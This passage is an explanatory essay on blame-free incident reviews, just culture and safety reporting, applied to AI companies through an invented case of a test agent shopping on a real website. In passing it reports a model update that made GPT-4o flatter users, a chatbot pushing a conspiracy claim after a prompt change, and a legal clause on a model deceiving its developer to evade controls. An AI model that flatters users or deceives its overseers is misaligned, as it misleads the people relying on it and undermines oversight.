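# Blame-free learning from AI failures and senior leadership's part in managing AI risk

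## Error, blame and risk: the basic ideas

In blame-free learning, an organisation responds to failure by looking for the conditions that made a mistake likely, and does not punish people for honest mistakes. Aviation took up the idea early. ICSI's *The essentials for a just and fair culture* (2026), a guide from a French institute for industrial safety, traces it to the 1970s, when people in the industry began to argue that encouraging reports did more for safety than punishing those involved. Hospitals, nuclear plants and software firms have since developed their own versions, and AI companies now face the same task with systems that fail in some unfamiliar ways. Senior leaders have a part in this because their decisions, such as those about deadlines and staffing, create many of the conditions behind mistakes. They also decide how much risk to take, which depends on how likely a harm is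 and how bad it would be.

In an invented example, an engineer at an AI company wants to test whether an AI agent, a language model that can operate software and websites by itself, can shop online. The test is meant to run on a dummy copy of a web shop, but the engineer starts it from a configuration file left over from another job, and one setting in that file still points to the real shop. Over forty minutes, the agent places thirty-one orders with a small retailer, pays for them with a company card and files a complaint about slow delivery. The retailer's owner phones the company the next morning.

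A manager who wants to know who made the mistake can find out within hours, because the log records the username. The engineer gets a warning and a training session, and someone adds a line in bold to the guide to running tests. The manager has the facts right, since the engineer did launch the test with the wrong setting.

Such a launch has several causes besides the engineer's mistake. The names of the two settings differ by one word. The real web is the default, because another team needed it in the spring and nobody changed it back. The dummy shop had been down for days, so people were borrowing files from each other. Nothing on the network stopped a test agent from reaching a payment page. The colleague who used to check launches had moved to a product release. Two other engineers had made the same mistake within the past month, noticed it in time and told no one. Sacking the engineer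 would fix none of these problems, and another engineer could make the same mistake.

### The person and the system

The psychologist James Reason gave these two kinds of search their usual names, the "person approach" and the "system approach". *Human error* (Reason, 2000) explains that the person approach attributes unsafe acts to forgetfulness, carelessness or worse, while the system approach expects errors even in the best organisations and treats them as consequences of earlier causes in the system. Managers who take the person approach discipline and retrain people, put up posters and add procedures. Those who take the system approach change the conditions in which people work and build defences that assume someone will still make a mistake.

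Reason granted that blaming an individual, as the person approach does, is emotionally more satisfying than blaming an institution, suits managers, and is legally convenient, at least in Britain. His objection was mostly practical. In aviation maintenance, assessors had judged about 90% of quality lapses to be blameless, so discipline addresses only a small part of the problem. Mishaps also fall into patterns, with the same circumstances provoking similar errors in different people, as they did with the three engineers.

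Two terms from the same article recur throughout the field. An active failure, such as the launch, is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, and its effect is usually immediate and short-lived. A latent condition is a weakness in design, staffing, rules or incentives that goes unnoticed until it contributes to a failure. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, procedure writers and top management, and those decisions need not have been mistakes. The default setting, for example, made sense in the spring. Some latent conditions, such as time pressure, provoke errors on the spot, while others, such as the open network, leave a lasting hole in the defences. Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving, so that an accident gets through only when the holes in many slices line up.

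The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) describes a similar, real case from an operating theatre. A nurse a few weeks into the job set up three infusion pumps, machines that feed drugs into a vein at a fixed rate. One was a slightly unfamiliar model. The anaesthetist, who normally had time to check the pumps, came late from another operation and only glanced at them. During surgery one drug flowed freely and the patient received an overdose, but recovered. When the hospital reviewed the case two weeks later, the anaesthetist thought the nurse had put the tubing in wrongly, and the nurse thought the anaesthetist had not checked properly. Someone had thrown the tubing away, so nobody could establish who was right. Neither of them knew whether a pump could have a built-in guard against free flow. The typical response would be to retrain the nurse. The Institute of Medicine objects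 that this leaves the equipment, the scheduling and the induction of new staff unchanged, so the same error would probably happen again.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), who apply the study of industrial disasters to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, fault the cheese picture for treating failure as random. They point out that accidents can happen when every component does what it should, because the danger lies in how the parts interact. The complaint about randomness seems a little hard on Reason, who did trace the holes back to decisions. But their point about interaction fits the invented case quite well, where nothing was broken and the default, the borrowed files and the open network had each been useful to somebody. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, the assumptions in an accident model shape how an analysis is done and then what it finds. A team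 using the cheese picture will therefore probably find holes, because it is looking for them.

Even Reason could be too quick to blame individuals. His article's example of active failures is the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, where he writes that the operators wrongly violated procedures. A later report, summarised in *Chernobyl*, a page by the consultancy Aerossurance, concluded that the operators did put the reactor into a dangerous state, but that they did not break a number of vital operating rules in doing so, because nobody had set those rules out. Nor had anyone told the operating organisation how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power.

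### Why the culprit looks obvious afterwards

People favour the person approach partly because of hindsight bias. Once they know how something turned out, they overrate how likely it was and how easily others could have seen it coming. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how probable each of four endings had been. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. This was the widest gap in the experiment. The average over 24 such comparisons was 10.8 percentage points, and all 24 went in the same direction, including those where students had read a false ending.

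The original result is less well established than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failed ones, in 2024 and 2025. Experiments in which people judge somebody's decision are more useful evidence for incident reviews.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students about a city that could pay someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter in case of flooding. The watchman would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring him was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the students who decided before any flood, 24% wanted the watchman. Of those who heard the same evidence after a flood, 57% held the city liable for not having a watchman. In one version, the judge warned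 the students about hindsight and told them to think of other ways things could have gone. The warning made no real difference, as 56% of the students who heard it held the city liable, against 58% of those who did not.

A closely related bias is outcome bias, in which people rate a decision lower because its result was bad. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* reports an experiment at a Dutch medical centre in which 62 supervisors of trainee doctors scored diagnostic decisions out of ten, with 5 a fail. Identical decisions averaged 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

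Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, found something similar for whole investigations. They gave 212 people the same three hospital incidents with the same findings and varied only what happened to the patient. Ratings of staff responsibility rose only slightly, from 2.99 out of 5 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died, but punitive recommendations rose from 42 to 67. Experts in patient safety were less punitive than the public, but they too were more punitive after a death, when 10 of the 41 chose a punitive recommendation, compared with 6 after a harmless outcome. These numbers are small, but they give little reason to think that experience alone protects a reviewer from being swayed by the outcome. If the shop's website had rejected the company card, the engineer's launch would have been just as careless or as understandable, but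 probably no manager would have heard of it.

### Incidents, near misses and the two cultures

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the work around it, caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. The thirty-one orders count as an incident even if the retailer loses nothing, because the company had meant the agent to stay off the real web. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident, but a safeguard or luck stopped it. The two engineers who noticed the setting in time each had a near miss.

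Laws and databases differ on what counts as an incident, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly requires harm too, but it makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Mature hazardous industries routinely collect reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for doing so in AI, so a company that records only what the law requires would have no record of the two earlier slips.

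A blame-free review, which software engineers call a blameless postmortem, examines the conditions that contributed to an incident and does not punish honest error. Just culture, a term that ICSI credits to David Marx in 1997, is an organisation-wide rule that protects people who report honest mistakes but not those who act recklessly or intend harm. The two ideas overlap, and people often use the terms interchangeably. If someone switches off a safeguard on purpose to win a bet, for example, a blame-free review can explain why the safeguard was so easy to switch off, but it should not be used to decide what happens to that person. Under just culture, the organisation can make that decision, and staff know beforehand roughly how it will treat different kinds of conduct.

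Safety culture is broader than either. It means the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. *Safety Culture* (1991), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), traces the term to the agency's 1986 report on Chernobyl. Many definitions have appeared since then. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, says that none is universal and includes "the way we do things around here" in its list. Because the term is vague, people can easily abuse it by blaming almost any failure on "culture" afterwards. It is more informative when applied to a particular conflict, such as when the invented company moved someone from the launch checks to help with the product release, and apparently nobody thought this needed discussing.

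Reactive risk management starts from something that has gone wrong, while proactive risk management looks for hazards, conditions that could lead to harm, before harm occurs. Reason thought latent conditions made the proactive kind possible, because a confusing setting or an open network can be found in advance even though the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee. Reactive management relies on lagging indicators, which count harms already done, such as incidents per quarter. Proactive management relies on leading indicators, which change before harm occurs. One might be the share of test launches that a second person has checked. When incidents are rare, a lagging count can stay at zero for a year whether a company is careful or just lucky. A leading indicator avoids that problem, but someone has to show that it is connected with harm.

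### What is different when an AI system fails

Most of these ideas come from industries where people operate machines that other people designed in detail. An AI model's behaviour instead comes out of training, for which developers choose the data, feedback and method, so a reviewer often has no faulty line of code to point to. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter its users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had gone wrong in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. This is close to what Kroll and colleagues mean by an accident without a failed component.

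The same input can also give different results, because most systems choose each next word partly at random. Rerunning a failed task may therefore reveal very little. If an agent fails on average once in 200 runs, there is about a 61% chance that 100 reruns would show no failure (0.995 to the power of 100), and a reviewer would need roughly 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. This makes records from the time of the incident more important. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, details of the tools an agent used and, where it exists, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Public incident databases usually have none of this information, and without it an investigator may be unable to work out why the agent failed.

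AI systems also involve many people. One team gathers data and another trains the model; someone else writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, and others build the software that connects the model to its tools. A customer may then use the result in a way none of them had in mind. A problem in any of these layers can be enough to cause a failure. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Signs of trouble can be just as scattered, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that no single company sees all of them. They leave open whether one model failing in the same way in a thousand places counts as one incident or a thousand.

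AI companies can also blame the model, a culprit that hospitals lack. "The model misbehaved" can end an inquiry as fast as "the nurse was careless", and more comfortably, since no one loses a job over it. Ezell and colleagues place an agent's own errors, such as misreading a page or choosing a bad plan, closest to the incident, but trace them to how developers built the system and the situation it was in. If the agent kept ordering after a genuine company address had appeared on the page, reviewers should include that in their account. They should also ask what in its training favoured finishing the task over stopping, and why it could reach a checkout at all. Retraining a model may be a real repair because it can change every copy, whereas retraining a nurse does nothing for the next nurse. But it still leaves the network open to whichever model comes next.

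None of the remedies works well alone. Nobody can review the two earlier slips until the engineers who made them report them, and they are unlikely to do so if the last person who spoke up got a warning. Engineers also need to see that reports lead to repairs, because ICSI lists the feeling that "nothing comes of it" among the reasons people stop reporting. Repairs in turn depend on a review that looked beyond who made the mistake. Searching for hazards covers problems that no one could have reported because they have not happened yet, but it works better when past reviews have shown where to look. Engineers can report the confusing default, but they need leaders to change it for every team, bring back the colleague who checked launches or delay a product release. Staff will notice how leaders respond the first time a report arrives at an inconvenient moment.

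## Getting people to report what went wrong

The two engineers who noticed the wrong setting in time and told nobody may have been making a sensible choice for themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their company has a 5% chance of finding a mistake nobody reports, and a 30% chance of punishing a mistake that someone does report. Even if the company punishes every hidden mistake it finds, an engineer who stays silent has a 5% risk of punishment, compared with 30% for one who reports. Reporting is then the better choice only if the punishment for hiding a mistake is more than six times as bad as that for admitting it (0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6). If twenty engineers make the same mistake in a year and all stay silent for this reason, the company will find out about roughly one. Engineers who report take on the risk of punishment, while most of the benefit goes to other people, such as the next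 engineer or the owner of the web shop.

The company would have to find over 30% of hidden mistakes, six times as many as now, before silence became the riskier choice. It could also threaten much harsher punishment for concealment, but anyone who had already kept quiet once would then have a stronger reason to continue. If the company instead protects people who report, and their chance of punishment falls from 30% to 1%, reporting becomes the safer choice. It would be safer by only four percentage points, though, and an hour-long form or an embarrassing meeting could easily outweigh that. People also act on the risk they perceive, so if one colleague gets a warning after speaking up, others can stop believing a written promise of protection.

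The fear is probably realistic in many workplaces. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies how organisations learn from failure, has asked managers what share of the failures in their organisations truly deserve blame, and they usually answer 2% to 5%. When she asks what share the organisation treats as blameworthy, they say 70% to 90%. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from conversations Edmondson recounted in a 2011 magazine article.

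### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. A NASA history written for the reporting system's fiftieth anniversary (NASA, 2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

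The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975 but soon arranged for the space agency NASA to receive the reports instead. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that these powers would discourage people from trusting and using the programme. NASA had researchers who studied human error and no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

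Anyone involved in aviation can send in a report, on paper or online. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen each report within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it. They combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study, during which an analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. The reporter's name and address are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing, after which it has no name to disclose. Staff then remove anything else that could identify people, put the finished record in a public database and destroy the original.

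In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA adds two promises. It will not ask NASA for reports that could identify people, and it will not use a report, or anything derived from one, to take action against anybody. If it learns of a violation another way, such as from a radar record, it can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it.

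This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that shows the person to be unqualified or incompetent, and if the FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years. The confidentiality promise also excludes reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA forwards to the authorities with the names included.

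Besides removing the 30% risk in the invented example, the system protects a pilot who reports an eligible violation from the penalty even if the FAA finds out about it. A pilot who keeps quiet still faces a 5% chance of being found out. So even a completely selfish pilot has a reason to file, and to do so within ten days, while the details are still fresh.

The system took in about 400 reports a month at first. NASA now puts the usual figure at over 10,000 a month and the total at more than 2.3 million. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports. Over half came from airline and air-taxi pilots, and only 260 came from mechanics. Analysts issued 36 alerts that month. They cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but the people who receive the alerts sometimes fix it anyway. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that crews would not mistake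 closed pavement for a taxiway. Researchers and regulators also search the database for patterns, and a monthly newsletter retells selected reports for other crews.

NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents all this has prevented. The reports cannot show how common a problem is either, because people choose whether to send them. They are much better at revealing that a problem exists, as a single report from the earlier crew could have done in 1974.

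### Telling honest error from recklessness

A promise never to punish anyone would also protect people who act recklessly. Just culture therefore needs a test that staff can understand in advance. A common version, based on David Marx's work, distinguishes three kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | What it means | Usual response | In the invented web-shop case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The person meant to do the right thing but slipped, forgot or misjudged | Console the person and repair the conditions | The engineer believed the file pointed to the dummy shop |
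| Risky habit | The person took a shortcut without seeing the danger, or thought it was justified | Coach the person and remove the reason for the shortcut | The engineer borrowed a file without reading all its settings, as colleagues did |
| Recklessness | The person knew of a serious, unjustified risk and took it anyway | Discipline | The engineer knew the file pointed to the real shop but launched to meet a deadline |

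Reason's 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* adds a substitution test, which he credits to the human-factors specialist Neil Johnston. Reviewers ask whether someone else with similar training and experience would probably have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual makes little sense. For the engineer, the answer is clearly yes, because two colleagues had made the same mistake within the past month. The launch was an honest error, and a formal warning would be unfair as well as useless.

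The borrowed file is a little harder to judge. Everyone was borrowing files because the dummy shop was down, so the engineer passes the substitution test here too. But a whole team can develop a dangerous habit, and each member would then pass the test. Passing can show that it is wrong to single out one person, but not that the habit is safe. The company still has to get the dummy shop running again and persuade people to check what they borrow.

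Hindsight can also distort the test, because colleagues who know about the thirty-one orders may sincerely believe they would have spotted the setting. Warning people about hindsight made no real difference in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment, so it is probably better not to tell participants what went wrong. The company could give a few engineers the same file and task and see how many check the setting.

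The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) contains a version of this test for aviation. It defines just culture as one that does not punish people for actions "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Unlike the American system, it makes some reporting compulsory. Pilots, mechanics, controllers and certain others must report significant safety risks within 72 hours of learning of them, and their organisation then has up to 72 hours to inform the authorities. Organisations must also run a voluntary channel for everything else.

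The protections cover both the person who reports and anyone the report mentions. Employers may not treat either worse because of what the reporter disclosed. Authorities may not use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Subject to national criminal law, authorities also must not prosecute an unintended breach that they know about only because someone reported it. Only designated staff may see names, unless an investigation absolutely requires otherwise, and no names go into the national database.

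People lose these protections for wilful misconduct, or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The web-shop launch would fall far short of that threshold. Under the regulation's preamble, people should also lose protection if they intentionally fail to report an event they had a duty to report, which makes staying silent less attractive.

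In a review five years after the regulation took effect, the European Commission credited it with more and better reports, but also described difficulties in applying the just-culture provisions. This seems unsurprising, because an authority can count reports much more easily than it can tell whether an employer quietly held one against someone.

### Two objections to just culture

Some doctors think the emphasis on systems has gone too far. In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two leading figures in the field, argued that a no-blame approach suits innocent slips but not clinicians who repeatedly ignore a sound rule. Their main example was hand washing, which prevents infections. Staff at many hospitals skipped it about half the time, even after years of campaigns and better-placed dispensers. They proposed warnings and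 counselling first, then a week's suspension from treating patients for clinicians who still would not comply. They wanted such penalties only where the evidence for a rule is strong, staff know the rule, the hospital has made it practical to follow, and audits are fair.

Just culture already largely allows for this, because somebody who keeps taking the same shortcut after repeated coaching is moving from a risky habit towards recklessness. But Wachter and Pronovost were complaining about what hospitals did, and many hospitals seldom went as far as disciplining anyone. Another objection to their argument is that when half of the staff break a rule, the rule or the workplace is probably at fault. Their conditions partly answer this. A company that required a second person to check each launch could fairly discipline someone who kept avoiding an available checker, but not if it had moved the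 only checker to a product release. To keep people reporting, the company would also be wise to look for such breaches through routine audits rather than in the reports.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that labels such as "honest error" and "recklessness" are judgements people make about an act, not properties of the act itself. The judgement usually comes afterwards, often from somebody with more power than the person being judged. Dekker therefore thinks that who gets to draw the line between them matters more than where it lies.

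The American waiver illustrates his point. It covers violations that are "inadvertent and not deliberate". Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, an article from a law firm, describes a case in which a judge found that an airman's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears such appeals, agreed. A careful pilot reading the rule beforehand might have assumed that any violation that was not deliberate counted as inadvertent.

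Organisations cannot get rid of this discretion, but they can decide in advance who will exercise it. European employers must consult staff representatives before adopting internal just-culture rules, and each country must name a body that employees can complain to. At the invented company, the manager who moved the launch checker should not judge the engineer, because moving it was one of the causes. Colleagues who know the work could advise, and the engineer could have a right of appeal. These safeguards make arbitrary judgements less likely, though reviewers will still disagree about borderline cases.

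In later work, Dekker prefers to start by asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. The web shop's owner needs a refund, an explanation and some assurance that the failure will not happen again, and the engineer might well want to help with all three. This approach probably helps the injured party more than arguing over labels. It is less useful when someone knowingly took the risk and would take it again.

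### Why more reports may be good news

When leaders make reporting safe, the number of recorded errors often rises. Edmondson found this in a study of hospital drug errors, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises. She expected better-led nursing units to make fewer errors. The study covered eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about leadership and teamwork, and 159 replied.

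The units ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per thousand patient days. Units whose members rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Ratings of the unit's relationships and performance had almost the same correlation with detected errors. Sicker patients did not explain the relationship, which became slightly stronger after adjusting for severity of illness.

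Edmondson's explanation was that people in the better-led units were more willing to reveal mistakes. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed and interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. The manager of the unit ranked most open thought it essential not to punish people for mistakes. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had harmed a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

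The correlation with coaching also depended on how the investigators found each error. It was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31 for those that also showed up in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so few units. If good coaching had made nurses more careless, the errors in the charts should have shown a similar pattern. This supports Edmondson's reading, but the sample was only eight units, and her survey's direct measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation of 0.55, which missed her threshold for significance. She also acknowledged that her data could not separate errors made from errors detected. The study therefore does not show that the open units were safer, although people sometimes cite it that way.

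A rise in reports can mean more errors or more reporting, because the number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that people report. If a company has 100 errors in a year and staff report 10% of them, it gets 10 reports. If it has 60 errors the next year and staff report half, it gets 30. Reports have tripled even though errors have fallen by 40%. A manager with a target of fewer reports would see this as a failure, and might well bring the number back down by frightening staff out of reporting.

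Falling report counts are equally hard to interpret. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) covers a voluntary reporting programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, an American industry body. The programme's 292 participating members filed 210 reports in January 2025 but only 146 in June. Recorded violations of the regulations fell from six to none over the same period. The foundation suggested that winter weather might have raised the earlier figures, safety might have improved, or fewer people might be taking part. The aviation news service AIN, in *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025), thought lower participation was the more likely explanation because reports to NASA had stayed high.

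To interpret the number of reports, an organisation needs a second measurement that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Edmondson had the patients' charts, and AI companies have logs, which may be even better. If a search of the logs found twenty test launches aimed at the real web and staff had reported six of them, the reporting rate would be 30%, and the company could track that rate separately from the number of bad launches. But it would have to leave usernames out of the search, because engineers who thought their managers were using it to find culprits would have a new reason to hide things.

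### Reporting channels at AI companies

Some frontier developers set up channels for safety concerns before any law required them. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its commitments on dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised a way for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously, protection from retaliation and a route for taking reports to the board. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns the same year and had an anonymous hotline. The companies could change these arrangements at any time.

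California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this into law. The law, as published by FindLaw, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. It also bars contracts that prevent such disclosures. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but are protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

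Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send the person who used it a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the disclosures and responses with the company's officers and directors, except anyone accused in the disclosure. The monthly updates address the complaint that "nothing comes of it", and the quarterly sharing makes it harder for a middle manager to keep a concern from senior leaders.

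If an employee sues, the law makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee must show that their disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in, for example, a dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons.

The protection has considerable gaps, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes many of them. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected if they report such a risk without also pointing to a breach of the law, and it is unclear who qualifies. Contractors, who often do safety testing, have no protection.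 State fines for retaliation are capped at $10,000, although a successful lawsuit could cost a company much more. Someone who uses the anonymous channel in good faith but without reasonable cause may have no claim under SB 53 if their name leaks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, was also critical, but welcomed the duty to tell employees about their rights.

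A report to the state is useful only if someone there can understand it. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, the attorney general's office announced that it was hiring an AI expert, and American insiders might otherwise take their concerns to a European channel. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks similar to SB 53. Companies' duties to report incidents to governments are separate.

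There is little public evidence of how often staff use these channels. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised, aggregated information about whistleblower reports every year from January 2027, which should give a first indication. Until then, the visible cases are mostly disputes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 would probably not have covered the kind of public warning Kokotajlo wanted to be free to give, because it protects disclosures to managers and authorities.

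In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. In June a former xAI engineer sued in a California court. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that the company dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot Grok. These are allegations, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are true. They may still discourage other employees from reporting problems, because those employees have to guess from the same news stories whether they would be dismissed for it.

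Even if SB 53 worked perfectly, it would do little for the engineer with the wrong configuration file. Thirty-one unwanted orders are far from being a catastrophic risk, and the two earlier slips are even further from being one. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who expose a danger their employer is ignoring. Someone who admits their own mistake has a different problem, because the company might say it is punishing the mistake and not the disclosure. The aviation waiver deals with this situation, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

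An AI company could create its own waiver without waiting for a law. Anonymity would probably help less than it does in aviation, because the launch log already contains the username and a small team can often guess who wrote a report. The company would have to promise that anyone who reports an honest error within, say, ten days will face no discipline for it, even if someone later finds the same error in the log. It could have someone outside the engineers' chain of command receive the reports, and it could tell the whole team what it changed because of them.

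## How a blame-free review is carried out

After the web shop's owner phones, someone at the company has to find out how the thirty-one orders happened. Software companies have a fairly settled procedure for this, and Google has described its version in unusual detail. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on keeping large online services running, sets out the principles. A later workbook chapter with the same title compares a bad review of a real incident with a good one.

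### Triggers, evidence and the timeline

Google advises teams to decide in advance which events will need a review. Its common triggers include any loss of data, a user-visible outage beyond a certain threshold, a slow recovery, and intervention by an engineer, such as undoing a release. Another is a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem before any alarm went off. Anyone with a stake in an event can also request a review.

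The web-shop launch qualifies because the retailer noticed the orders before the company did. If managers ordered reviews only when upset, staff would reasonably take each one as an accusation. Fixed triggers make reviews routine. They also reduce outcome bias, since a team cannot skip a review just because nobody complained. An AI company might add a trigger for any agent that contacts a system outside its permitted list, even if the contact does no harm.

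The company should stop the harm by cancelling the orders, then save the evidence before anyone repairs anything. In the hospital case, someone threw away the tubing, so nobody could establish how the overdose had happened. A well-meaning colleague could destroy evidence here by correcting the configuration file within minutes of the phone call, so someone should first copy the file, the launch log and the payment records. Google's tools automatically copy the chat logs, the timeline and the names of those in charge of the response into a draft. Finishing the review quickly also helps, because people still remember the details. Google's example of a bad review came out four months after the incident, and its good one in less than a week.

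The reviewer then builds a timeline, which is more useful if it records beside each event what people could see at that moment. With only a list of events, a reader who knows the outcome can easily judge earlier decisions in hindsight. This continuation of the invented case shows such a timeline.

| Time | What happened | What people could see |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 14:02 | The engineer copied a colleague's file | The file had worked for the colleague's job |
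| 14:05 | The engineer launched the test | The launch screen showed the file's name but not the address of the shop |
| 14:09 | The agent placed its first order | The dashboard showed "order completed", as it would in a successful test |
| 14:49 | The agent placed its last order | No alarm had gone off |
| Tuesday, 09:30 | The retailer phoned | The company learned that the shop was real |

The right-hand column makes it easy to understand why the engineer watched an agent shop at a real store for forty minutes and did nothing. It also shows that the launch screen and the dashboard both need fixing.

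### Why each decision made sense at the time

To fill in that column, the reviewer has to talk to people, preferably before they compare memories. Google asks reviewers to assume that the people involved meant well and acted sensibly, given what they knew. If a decision now looks foolish, the reviewer has to find out what information was missing or misleading.

John Allspaw, who helped to bring blameless postmortems into the software industry while at Etsy, has recommended asking "how" more than "why". "Why did you use that file?" sounds like a demand for an excuse, so people tend to give one. "How did you choose a file?" prompts the engineer to describe the work, and they may mention that the dummy shop had been down for days.

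Senior people can easily undermine a blame-free review. In an invented exchange in Google's workbook, a vice-president says someone must have known beforehand that a change was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened to that person. An engineer suggests asking instead whether there were any warning signs and why people might have dismissed them. These questions cover the same facts, but nobody has to name a colleague to answer them.

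The assumption of good intentions will occasionally be wrong. If an interview reveals that the engineer knew the shop was real and launched anyway, the reviewer should refer the matter to whoever applies the company's just-culture rule and keep studying why the launch was possible. People will probably speak less freely if they know this can happen. The company can limit this effect by stating in advance what conduct would lead to a referral and barring the reviewer from recommending punishment.

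### The case against a single root cause

Many reviewers look for causes with the "five whys", a method from the carmaker Toyota. They ask why the incident happened, then why that cause existed, and so on about five times until they reach a "root cause". In the web-shop case, the agent bought from a real shop because the file pointed to the real web. The file did so because that was the default. It was the default because another team had needed it in the spring, and it stayed that way because nobody was responsible for default settings. The company appoints someone to look after the defaults and closes the review.

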